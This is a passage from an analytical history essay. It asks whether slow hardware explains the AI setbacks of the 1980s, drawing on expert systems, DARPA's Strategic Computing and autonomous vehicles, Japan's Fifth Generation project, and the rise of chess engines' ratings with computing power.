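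Faster computers would have helped expert systems that processed large amounts of data. In the worst case, a program testing a rule with three conditions against 1,000 facts must consider 1,000³, or a billion, combinations. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten times as many facts in the same time. Programmers found ways to avoid most of this work, but it still limited what rule-based programs could do with a large company's records.

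Slow computers may also partly explain why the industry relied on experts' rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe "high-road" systems, which reason from first principles and which they considered usually too slow for large practical problems. Most expert systems that companies bought took a middle road, combining experts' rules with ready-made tactics for solving problems. A program that could reason from how disk drives and controllers work might have handled a new drive without a new rule. On this view, a shortage of computing power forced the industry to settle for rules that later proved expensive to maintain.

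This is plausible, but it gives the compute-starvation account only limited support. Bobrow and colleagues blame the slowness on the very small steps these systems took towards solving a big problem. A method that needs many small steps faces a combinatorial explosion if it has to choose between alternatives at each one. Somebody would also have had to write down the first principles. Learning from past cases might have made the interviews unnecessary, and it can use a great deal of computing. But it is a different method, so its later success supports only the weak form of the account.

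### Why databases did better

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies began to sell at about the same time. A relational database stores records in tables and lets users request data without specifying how to find it. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold idea that many thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built prototypes, and start-ups with university connections turned the idea into products. Oracle, the best known of these start-ups, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

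Databases and expert systems had access to the same improving hardware, so the reason only databases thrived is more likely to be how each acquires its contents than a difference in computing power. A clerk can add an order to a database without knowing anything about the million others in it, but adding a rule to XCON took somebody who understood VAX components, the rule language and the existing rules. A faster computer with a bigger disk lets a company store more records and search them sooner, so databases gained directly from Moore's law. Expert systems also ran faster, but they still contained only the rules people had found time to write.

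Databases would probably have had a larger market than expert systems even if rules had been easy to maintain. Every large company keeps records, but only some have a decision valuable enough to automate and simple enough to express in rules.

### What survived

Expert systems remained in use after the market for them shrank. Weinreb, after leaving the industry, called them "a fine thing" and said they were still widely used, though often not in Lisp. American Express used one to help staff decide whether to approve purchases, with an estimated annual return of 45–67%. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst recalls a United Airlines speaker saying in 1984 that a pricing system built in-house was bringing in over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed at the time that the speaker had misspoken, so the figure is doubtful. The same analyst recalls that the standard demonstration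 from Teknowledge, a leading expert-system company, was a program of about 40 rules for choosing wine.

Other software absorbed many of the techniques. The National Research Council traces rule-based ideas into databases and optimisation methods, and AI's ways of reasoning with uncertainty into manufacturing control and medical diagnosis. XCON's task, configuring customers' orders, became an industry of its own. Datamation's *Configuring success*, from the late 1990s, reports estimated sales of $200 million a year for configuration software, expected to triple by 2000. Phillips counts Trilogy and i2, two of the companies selling such business software, as modern expert-system firms. They built knowledge of a particular industry into their products, so customers had less to write, and charged for the consulting that was still necessary.

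People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, they stopped calling it AI. Falling sales of products labelled "expert systems" therefore exaggerate the decline in their use, and are a better measure of how many customers still wanted to buy a shell and write the rules themselves. Even LMI had a successor in Gensym, founded by the group that had developed LMI's expert system for controlling industrial processes and left in 1986. By 1999 Gensym had annual revenues of $35 million, more than three times LMI's sales in 1984.

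## Two state programmes that paid for faster machines

In the early 1980s the Japanese and American governments each started a roughly ten-year programme to build much faster computers for AI. These programmes were the closest thing in the period to an experiment on the compute-starvation account. If researchers already had workable methods and lacked only speed, machines far faster than those on the ordinary market should have let them build working systems much sooner.

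Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982. *ARPA and SCI*, a 2018 review of Roland and Shiman's book, recounts how DARPA used the fear of Japan to win money from Congress for its Strategic Computing programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together and see what they made possible. According to a history by the Good Science Project, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought politicians would pay only for things they could picture. DARPA therefore promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage battles.

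### The speeds DARPA thought AI needed

DARPA's plan of October 1983 is unusual among AI proposals because it attaches a computing requirement to almost every task:

| Task | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vision for a vehicle moving at up to 60 km/h | 10–100 BIPS |
| Route planning and navigation for the same vehicle | 7,000 rule firings a second |
| Expert systems for naval battle management | 10 BIPS |
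| Understanding English in the same system | 1 BIPS |
| Recognising 10,000 words from any speaker | 20 BIPS |
| Recognising speech in a fighter cockpit, first version | 40 MIPS |

The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran at 30 to 40 million instructions per second (MIPS). Existing expert systems fired 50 to 100 rules a second, where firing a rule means examining it and acting on it. Each firing could take tens of thousands of instructions.

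DARPA's planners got the vehicle's figures by scaling up from laboratory experiments. They described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it travelled along a corridor. To move at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the same program would have needed a computer about 1,300 times as fast. The planners wrote that existing machines were "far too slow to execute the vision algorithms in real-time", which implies that the algorithms were good enough.

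The planners were much less sure of the requirement than they appear in the table. Eleven pages after the first vision estimate, they put the vehicle's long-range needs at 1 trillion operations a second. They called this a millionfold improvement on reasonably priced machines, which they said ran at less than 100 million operations a second. But 1 trillion is only 10,000 times 100 million. Their figures for the vision gap therefore range from 250-fold to a millionfold.

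### How long ordinary progress would have taken

Dividing each requirement by what was available in 1983 gives the size of the gap, and the number of doublings needed to close it gives a date:

| Requirement | Gap | Doublings | Date, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule firings | 70- to 140-fold | 6–7 | 1995–1997 |
| Vision, 10 BIPS against 40 MIPS | 250-fold | 8 | 1999 |
| Vision, 100 BIPS against 30 MIPS | 3,300-fold | 12 | 2007 |
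| Vision, 1 trillion operations against 100 million | 10,000-fold | 13 | 2010 |

These dates are for the largest computers on the market. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt. DARPA's planners thought that these limits alone meant shrinking existing systems by a factor of 10 to 10,000. Computers small enough for the vehicle would therefore reach the required speed later than the largest ones.

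One programme was due to end in 1993, and its planners expected a single processor to get only 20 to 30% faster each year, or 6 to 14 times faster in a decade. They could not wait for that, so they bet on parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors. By about 1990 they wanted a signal-processing machine that could do 1 trillion operations a second, and general-purpose machines with 1,000 processors.

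### The machines that DARPA got

The best known was the Connection Machine, from a new company called Thinking Machines. It had about 65,000 very simple processors, all working at once. Roland and Shiman report that the second model, released in April 1987, could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems by 1988. If an arithmetic operation counts as one instruction, the Connection Machine reached the low end of the vision range about eleven years ahead of ordinary computers. But it was a cube about five feet on a side, so it took up at least eight times the space available in the vehicle.

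DARPA's money had therefore advanced hardware roughly as the planners hoped, but it did less for AI. Thinking Machines had designed its first model for AI programs that manipulate symbols. By 1987 Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on parallel computers, saw that the machine had great potential for numerical calculation, and he paid for an upgrade that made it better at arithmetic. DARPA placed at least sixteen of the second model with various organisations over the next two and a half years.

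John Alic's review of Strategic Computing's history, *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), notes that 90% of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. After about 1990 the government absorbed Strategic Computing into a larger programme for supercomputers and networks. Alic calls the larger programme's focus on number-crunching "a far stretch" from machine intelligence. Scientists running large calculations probably gained more from DARPA's fastest machines than AI researchers did.

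AI groups did get some of the new hardware. DARPA planned to buy them 25 to 40 Lisp machines a year, though each ran at little more than 1 MIPS. Carnegie Mellon designed a parallel computer called Warp with vision as one of its first uses, and its builders worked closely with the university's vision researchers. A standard Warp had ten processors and could do up to 100 million arithmetic operations a second. That was much faster than a Lisp machine, but only a hundredth of the minimum DARPA thought a vehicle's vision needed.

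### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built DARPA's vehicle, a fibreglass box on eight wheels with a camera in front and racks of computers inside. The company had only months to prepare for a demonstration, so it bought tested products. The first version ran on a commercial image processor and several Intel boards that were essentially personal computers.

The driving program worked in a cycle:

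1. The vision software looked for the edges of the road in the camera's image.
2. It calculated a line of points down the middle.
3. A second program compared these points with the previous set and rejected them if they differed too much.
4. That program then chose a path, and a third program turned the wheels to follow it.

In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. The vision software steered for 870 metres, and the vehicle relied on stored data for most of the rest.

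After that, progress became much harder. The vision software behaved differently from one month to the next, and sometimes from one test to the next. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt tracked in by other vehicles, and low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road all confused the software. The engineers had hoped for one method of finding the road but needed several. One worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but failed on curves.

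Slow computers caused some of this trouble. The University of Maryland developed a method that solved the problem with curves, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's machines and was left for the next phase. The flat-ground method remained attractive because it was fast. The vehicle could also drive faster than its computers could process what was ahead, so it had to estimate part of its path.

But computer speed does not explain why the software mistook shadows and reflections for features of the road. A program that misreads an image will normally misread it just as badly on a faster computer. Carnegie Mellon's researchers gave their programs more time by driving their Navlab vehicle slowly. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, which gave the computer 100 times as long for each metre as it would have had at 36 km/h. In 1991 the researchers still thought that no single vision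 system could cope with all roads, let alone open country.

Martin Marietta's vehicle kept improving. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks with software from Hughes, another contractor. That November it steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h and averaged 14 km/h on a road, still short of the 60 km/h that the 1983 plan had called for.

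DARPA then abandoned the development programme. The day after the November demonstration, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained to a visiting panel that the work was "too much demo-driven". Martin Marietta had spent much of its effort finding existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program was so specialised that the company could not test it in a car park. DARPA offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted it, and keeping it would have cost $3–4 million a year. The Army had shown little interest from the start. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

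The vehicle was a poor test of the strong form of the compute-starvation account because it never had the computing that DARPA thought it needed. Its Warp computer did not arrive until 1987, months before development ended. Contracts for the research meant to supply better methods also came late, and some of the researchers started work after Martin Marietta's first demonstration.

### What happened to the other applications

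The pilot's assistant is a better test, because its developers measured how far it fell short of the speed it needed. In March 1988 Lockheed ran its version in a simulated flight. The program diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' work. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would close that sixfold gap in about five years. The developers expected to close it sooner by moving the program to a parallel computer around 1990.

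The program was slow, but the project had a credible plan to speed it up and ended around 1991 for other reasons. According to the Good Science Project's history, the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. Its expert systems also gave the pilot conflicting advice, although Lockheed made some progress on that. The Air Force officers in charge, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that there had been too little research on reasoning with uncertain information, on modelling what a pilot wants, and on tools for building such systems.

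By contrast, DARPA had estimated that the Navy's system needed 10 billion instructions per second, but its first part was useful on far slower machines. This part was an expert system that tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped decide which to send where. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes some jobs that took the fleet's staff 15 hours. Another part went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, and the Navy liked it even though it could not keep up with events in real time.

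The Navy's system probably succeeded because its task was narrow and its developers worked closely with the people who would use it. They installed a test version next to the fleet's headquarters and fed it the same data the staff received. DARPA's more general effort went badly. The agency had hired the software companies IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to produce an expert-system tool for almost any application, one that could run 30,000 rules at 12,000 firings a second. The review *ARPA and SCI* reports that the fast hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up to use it. DARPA moved to software written for particular tasks. One such program, DART, planned transport for the 1991 Gulf War. The review cites Roland and Shiman's account that DART saved more than all of Strategic Computing had cost.

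DARPA's speed requirements were therefore poor predictors of what would work. Its estimate for speech also looks too high. The dictation software of 1997 handled more than 10,000 words on personal computers of a little over 100 MIPS, about 1/200 of DARPA's figure, though users first had to train it to their voices.

### Why DARPA cut the money

The programme's worst year was 1986. Congress had reduced military research spending and then passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic cuts across the government to shrink the deficit. President Reagan exempted military pay and his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share. Between January and July, the 1986 budget of DARPA's computing offices fell by 31%, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

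DARPA's leaders also had priorities that did not depend on how fast computers were. James Tegnalia, its acting director in late 1985, favoured weapons over computing research and held back some of the money. His successor, Robert Duncan, liked a plan for an aircraft that could fly at the edge of space, which cost $100 million in 1987.

Strategic Computing was meant to supply AI with computing, but its cuts fell mostly on the machines. The 1986 budget for parallel computers dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and it fell again to about $21 million in 1987. AI research lost much less, dropping from $21.5 million to $19.8 million before rising to $22.9 million. DARPA bought fewer prototypes, which delayed the software for them, and some applications did not get the parallel computers they expected. These cuts weaken any conclusion that AI failed despite having all the machines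 it could use.

Federal spending on AI research rose from $105.6 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, or about 27% a year, by the National Research Council's count. The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, so private customers left while total government support was still increasing. Some areas lost funding despite this growth. DARPA's cuts of 1986 fit Dan Weinreb's recollection that less DARPA money meant fewer sales for Symbolics. Strategic Computing recovered to $132 million in 1988, its highest yearly budget.

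By then Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who arrived in 1987, headed DARPA's computing office. He was more sceptical of AI than his predecessors, whom he compared to swimmers who pick a destination and struggle towards it whatever the current. He preferred to surf, by which he meant putting his limited money into technologies that were already advancing. AI did not look to him like one of them. He ended the contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, and he thought nobody yet understood expert systems well enough to build a general one. Of all the reasons for cutting AI, this comes closest to a technical judgement, and it concerned knowledge and methods. He and Squires kept backing parallel computers.

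### The cars that did drive themselves

Later vehicles show how DARPA's vision estimate compares with what driving actually needed. The speeds in this table are rough because they come from processor ratings, not measurements of the driving programs.

| Vehicle | Year | Computing on board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaMoRs, a van in Germany | 1987 | a few MIPS | 96 km/h on an empty motorway |
| Navlab 5, a minivan in the United States | 1995 | about 60 MIPS | steered itself for 98% of a trip across the country |
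| VaMP, a Mercedes in Germany | 1995 | perhaps several hundred MIPS | drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Denmark and back |
| Stanley, a Volkswagen in the United States | 2005 | roughly 10–20 BIPS | drove 212 km through desert |

The most surprising result came from Germany in 1987, when a van drove almost seven times as fast as DARPA's vehicle, which averaged 14 km/h that year. Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the military university in Munich, had fitted the van with several 16-bit Intel processors, each rated at less than 1 MIPS.

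It could do this because it looked at very little of each image. Dickmanns gave the computer a mathematical model of how a vehicle moves and how motorways curve. The program used the model to predict where the lane markings should appear in the next image, examined only small windows around those places, and corrected the model when the markings appeared elsewhere. This saved much more computing than any hardware available in 1987 could have supplied.

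The motorway was an easy place to drive because it had clear markings, gentle curves and no other traffic. DARPA also wanted a vehicle that could cross open country and recognise landmarks, and Dickmanns's van could do neither. But Martin Marietta had spent most of its time on following roads, and a few MIPS were enough to follow at least one kind of road.

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, found another way to use less computing. He trained a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. The network learned to turn an image directly into a steering direction, so nobody had to write rules for finding edges. At first it drove about as well as the hand-written programs. Chuck Thorpe, the project's manager, remembers that by 1990 Pomerleau was ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Thorpe called the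 network the most efficient use of the group's computing.

On the 1995 trip, Pomerleau and a colleague worked the pedals while a later program steered. Its computer was a portable workstation of about 60 MIPS, less than a hundredth of DARPA's lowest figure. The largest conventional computers already ran at 30 to 40 MIPS in 1983, but they were far too big and expensive to put in a minivan, so hardware progress made the trip possible. Still, if anybody had known how to write the steering program in 1983, a laboratory with access to such a computer could have tested it on recorded images at close to full speed.

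Stanley, the driverless vehicle that Stanford University built for DARPA's Grand Challenge desert race, fits DARPA's numbers much better. It won in October 2005, carrying six Pentium M computers that each ran at 1.6 billion cycles a second. At one to two instructions a cycle, together they executed 10 to 20 billion instructions a second, inside the range DARPA gave in 1983 for a vehicle of this kind. The date also falls between 1999 and 2007, the period the planners' figures imply.

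This is good evidence for a computing threshold in off-road driving, but Stanley also had advantages that no 1983 vehicle had. It navigated with satellite positioning, laser range finders and a detailed list of points along the route, and it used laser data to learn which ground in the camera's image was safe to drive on. The threshold might have been higher without these aids, or lower with a better program.

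### Japan's Fifth Generation

The Japanese programme was a purer test of the idea that AI needed fast hardware. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute in Tokyo called ICOT and staffed it with researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. Its leaders expected future computers to converse in ordinary language, translate, interpret pictures and give expert advice. They thought all of these abilities could be built from one basic operation, logical inference.

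ICOT built its computers for logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Suppose a program contains the facts that Taro is Hanako's parent and Hanako is Ken's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To check whether Taro is Ken's grandparent, the computer applies the rule and matches the two facts, which takes three logical inferences. The speed of such a computer is measured in logical inferences per second (LIPS).

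Computers of the early 1980s performed about 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, which was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. An ordinary computer needed roughly 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference, so the target was equivalent to 10 to 1,000 BIPS (billion instructions per second). DARPA's estimates for vision covered the same range.

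ICOT reached the lower end of its target speed range. Its first personal machines ran at around 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). By 1992 it had parallel machines with up to 512 processors, and the fastest could exceed 100 million LIPS under favourable conditions. The government had spent about ¥54 billion, or a little over $400 million. None of the machines could translate, converse or interpret pictures as the planners had described.

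Those tasks needed knowledge as well as inference. A translation program needs both meanings of "pen", a writing tool and an enclosure for pigs, and information about which is more likely in a given sentence. A faster machine draws conclusions from this knowledge sooner, but somebody still has to write it down, as with expert systems.

The combinatorial explosion used up much of the remaining gain, because even a thousandfold increase in LIPS lets a search go only a few steps deeper. Dividing the work among processors also made programming harder. Prolog, the established logic language, automatically tries another option when one fails. ICOT's parallel language dropped this feature because it was difficult to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so programmers had to write much of the search themselves.

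Meanwhile, ordinary computers were catching up, as they had with Lisp machines. By the early 1990s, a good workstation with an efficient Prolog compiler was about as fast as one of ICOT's specialised processors and could also run standard software, so companies had little reason to turn the prototypes into products.

ICOT's machines did work well on problems that were already completely formal. A theorem-proving program running on one of them settled several open questions in finite algebra, where the rules are few and exact and the difficulty is the number of cases. The strong form of the account held here, as it should for this sort of task.

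*ARPA and SCI* reports that most Western assessments call the project a failure. It also quotes a kinder assessment by Roland and Shiman, who credit the project with a substantial contribution to Japan's computing infrastructure. The project trained many researchers in parallel computing, which Japanese industry needed. But as a test of whether fast inference would bring general AI, its result was fairly clearly negative, because ICOT met the lower end of its speed target and still did not get the applications.

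### Did the programmes buy the wrong machines?

One defence of the compute-starvation account is that both governments bought hardware for the wrong kind of AI. Lisp machines and inference machines were good at manipulating symbols, but the methods that later succeeded in vision and speech learn from examples, which mostly takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. On this view, AI in 1990 was still short of the kind of computing it needed.

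This is a good criticism of the Fifth Generation, whose designers committed to logic at the start. It applies less well to Strategic Computing. Warp and the second Connection Machine were both fast at arithmetic, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon used Warp to train neural networks. Roland and Shiman note that DARPA's programme had discounted neural networks. Its hardware suited them anyway, and the networks produced one of the better driving programs of the period. Access to a fast, flexible machine seems to have been most valuable to people with ideas that DARPA's planners had not thought of.

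The criticism also supports only the weak form of the account, because buying the right machines in 1983 would have required knowing which methods would succeed, and hardly anybody knew that then.

### Were they too early?

The anonymous reviewer in *ARPA and SCI* argues that AI in the 1980s had far too little computing power to do anything useful, and would have lacked the methods to exploit more of it anyway. The first claim is too strong, since the Navy found its expert system useful in 1987 and the van in Germany drove on a few MIPS. The second claim fits most of the evidence from both programmes.

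DARPA's own size and speed requirements should have led its planners to expect from the start that the vehicle would be unfinished in 1993, however well the software went. Even if hardware speed doubled every two years, it would increase only 32-fold in a decade, an eighth of the smallest speedup needed for vision. Parallel machines could close that gap in a computer room but not inside a vehicle.

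DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles suggests that better chips alone would not have been enough. When DARPA first held the race in March 2004, computers of the necessary speed were already on sale. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered about 12 km of a course more than 200 km long. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a new course, although computers would have become only about 1.7 times as fast if their speed doubled every two years. Most of the improvement must have come from the teams' software, sensors and testing.

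## Computer chess: a field that kept getting faster machines

While most AI programs kept running on computers of about 1 MIPS, chess programs kept getting faster machines, even during the two downturns. Moravec calls chess the major visible exception to the plateau and attributes this to the game's prestige, which attracted big computer companies and designers of special-purpose machines. Chess is therefore a good test of what steady hardware growth could do for one branch of AI.

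Chess programmers still had access to large computers during the first downturn. Marsland (1991) recounts in *Computer Chess and Search* that both the American program Chess 4.6 and its Soviet rival Kaissa had moved to faster mainframes by the 1977 world computer championship. Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories then built Belle, which used special chess hardware and won the 1980 championship. The 1983 winner ran on a Cray supercomputer. In 1989, two years into the second downturn, IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had built the chess machine Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon.

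### Playing strength from 1956 to 1997

Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

Most of the figures below come from *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). The ratings are approximate, and several were converted from American chess classes, each 200 points wide.

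| Year | Program | Positions examined per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Earliest programs | about 20 | 800 |
| 1966 | Mac Hack | – | 1,400 |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 on a Cyber 176 supercomputer | – | 1,900 |
| 1982 | Belle | at least 17,000 | 2,200 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 700,000 | 2,500 |
| 1995 | Deep Thought 2 | 3–5 million | 2,600 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | 2,850 |

The first speed is an estimate from Moravec's statement that the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-million-fold. Belle's speed is a minimum, based on how many moves ahead it looked.

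Neither downturn is visible in these ratings. Programs gained about 50 points a year from 1966 to 1988 and about 40 a year from 1988 to 1997. The later period includes the second downturn, but the ratings are too rough for the difference to mean much. Lighthill listed chess among AI's disappointments in 1972, when programs were in the middle of a steady climb. Progress in chess did not prevent a downturn in the rest of AI. Deep Thought reached grandmaster level a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

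### How a chess program searches

A ply is one move by one player. A chess program examines its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. These possibilities form a game tree. The program can't follow most branches to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of plies and scores each position it has reached. The score depends mainly on which pieces each side has left, with smaller adjustments for factors such as king safety.

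The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest-scoring move on theirs. This is called minimax search. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* plies ahead means scoring about 35^*d* positions.

Alpha-beta pruning skips much of this work without changing the result. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It starts on a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen for nothing. The opponent will choose that reply or a better one, so the second move must be worse than the first, and the program can skip the other 34 replies. "Alpha" is the score the program can already guarantee, and "beta" is the limit the opponent can hold it to.

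The saving is greatest if the program always examines the best move first. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that the number of final positions then falls from *W*^*D* to *W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1, where *W* is the number of moves per position and *D* is the depth in plies. The half-brackets mean rounding *D*/2 up and down. With 35 moves per position:

| Plies | Without pruning | With the best possible pruning |
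|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

Pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach with the same amount of work, because each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9, instead of 35. Real programs came close to this ideal. Hsu and his co-authors report that searching one more ply required about six times the speed.

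### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Without pruning, a machine 1,000 times faster can search log 1,000 / log 35 = 1.9 plies deeper. With the best possible pruning, it can search 3.9 plies deeper, or about two moves by each player.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson measured how much those extra plies improved play. He had copies of Belle play each other, differing only in search depth. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points. A thousandfold speed-up, or about twenty years of hardware growth, was therefore worth nearly 800 points with pruning, which is almost 40 a year. Without pruning, it was worth about half that.

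Chess 4.5 similarly played more than one full class better on the Cyber 176 than on its usual computer, which was a tenth as fast.

Belle's gains from deeper search shrank beyond eight plies, which suggested that faster machines would soon stop helping. But Hsu and colleagues report that later machines kept improving at the old rate, and that Deep Thought played well above what Belle's results predicted for its speed. They were unsure why. Belle's designers may not have optimised it for deeper searches, or deep searches may need different chess knowledge for scoring positions.

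The combinatorial explosion affects chess as much as it does theorem proving. But in chess, searching one ply deeper turns an even match into a 76% score, so exponential growth in speed produced steady growth in strength.

Many AI researchers had wanted programs to consider only a few promising moves, as people do. Marsland writes that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts failed, while simple search on fast machines worked. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, began as a selective program and switched to full search when it moved to a faster computer. This is good evidence for the strong form of the compute-starvation account, because researchers had known about pruning since 1958 and mostly needed faster machines to exploit it.

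Selective search did become useful later. By the late 1980s, all the top programs used it to follow important lines beyond the normal depth. Deep Blue's designers gave the example of a typical 12-ply search in which some lines extended to about 36 plies.

### How much of the progress came from hardware?

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people until 2006 and the computer championship after that. In the 31 cases with both a rating and a speed, ten times as much computing went with a rating gain of 242 points, close to the gain of about 260 that Belle's result implies.

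They also found that differences in computing explained 88% of the variation in strength. The computing that programs used grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, that growth comes to 34 points a year, out of an average yearly improvement of 38 points.

These figures probably exaggerate hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same decades, so comparing playing strength with computing speed counts much of the gain from better programs as a gain from hardware. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that computing's contribution implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

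Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades. She attributes about half of this progress to hardware, though she calls the estimates very noisy. Part of her evidence is that two versions of the program Rybka, the older from 2006, differed by more than 200 points on equivalent hardware. She also doubts an earlier claim that each extra ply that hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989 had raised the best programs by 200 points, because this would leave almost no room for gains from better software.

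The two studies' estimates are closer than they look. Chess programmers commonly assume that doubling a processor's speed adds about 60 points. At that rate, 38% more computing a year adds 28 points, a little over half of Grace's 50. The studies therefore differ partly in their estimates of how fast programs improved and partly in the share of that improvement attributed to faster processors.

### New programs on old computers, and the reverse

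A more direct approach is to vary the computing power each program gets. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring how little computing a new program needs to beat an old program on an old computer, and how much an old program needs to beat a new program on a new computer. The two results can differ because programmers design programs for the computers of their time.

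Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already tried something close to the first test. He ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, and slowed-down copies of itself, using older programs to calibrate the ratings. He slowed the copies by limiting how many positions they could examine, then converted those limits into MIPS. Stockfish's rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a good personal computer in 1994.

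Deep Blue used far more computing to reach the same level. Moravec estimates that its chess chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS general-purpose computer. Hsu and colleagues estimate that examining one position takes 2,000 to 3,000 instructions, which would make Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second equivalent to 400,000 to 600,000 MIPS. On either estimate, better software reduced the computing needed by a factor of thousands.

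The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran at about half the speed Stockfish needed. With software like Stockfish, one of them might have played at grandmaster level when the best programs of the time were still masters. This is speculative, because Hippke did not reduce the memory to match older machines and his estimates of computing power could be off by up to 50%. But it suggests that even in chess, better methods could have replaced a lot of hardware.

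Programmers in 1983 may not have been able to write such a program, however. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and running thousands of test games on a supercomputer would have been extremely expensive. Fast, cheap computers therefore probably also helped to produce the better software.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) matched Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure how far behind it was.

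He then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Good processors had become only eight times faster over that period, which raised the older version's rating by 189 points. The newer version was rated 379 points higher than the older one on a public rating list, and 631 points higher in the Stockfish team's own tests.

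Hippke divided 189 by each of these gaps and concluded that computing explained 30–50% of the progress. This looks too high, because both gaps compare the programs on equal hardware and so already exclude the effect of faster processors. Adding the 189 points to each gap gives total gains of 568 and 820, of which hardware supplied 33% and 23%. All the games were very fast, and these programs came long after the AI winters, so hardware's share may have been different in the 1970s and 1980s.

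### Steady progress and a sudden defeat

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match that was level before the last game. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion under standard time limits, and the match received enormous publicity.

Chess programs' ratings rose steadily for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the ratings on a Swedish list of the best programs between 1984 and 2018, and found none equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and happened partly because the list's organisers had switched to faster computers.

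The match result seemed abrupt because only one side could win. A player rated 100 points below an opponent should score 36%, and one rated 100 points above should score 64%. A program that gains 40 to 50 points a year covers that 200-point difference in four or five years, going from likely loser to likely winner without any change in its rate of improvement.

Extrapolating from chess ratings would have given a fairly good estimate of when a computer would beat the world champion. The best programs of 1984 were about 600 points below Kasparov's later rating, a gap that would take 12 to 15 years to close, so the estimate would have been 1996 to 1999. Yet five experts at a conference in 1984 gave answers ranging from five years to never, with two saying about the end of the century. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that it would happen within ten years.

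Deep Blue's designers made a more detailed forecast. When Deep Thought lost to Kasparov in 1989, it was rated about 350 points below him. They added 200 points because Kasparov could study its games in advance, for a gap of 550. Each extra ply of search was worth 200 points and required about six times the speed, so they needed about three more plies and 6³ = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions a second, which made the target about 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue was examining 200 million a second when it beat Kasparov.

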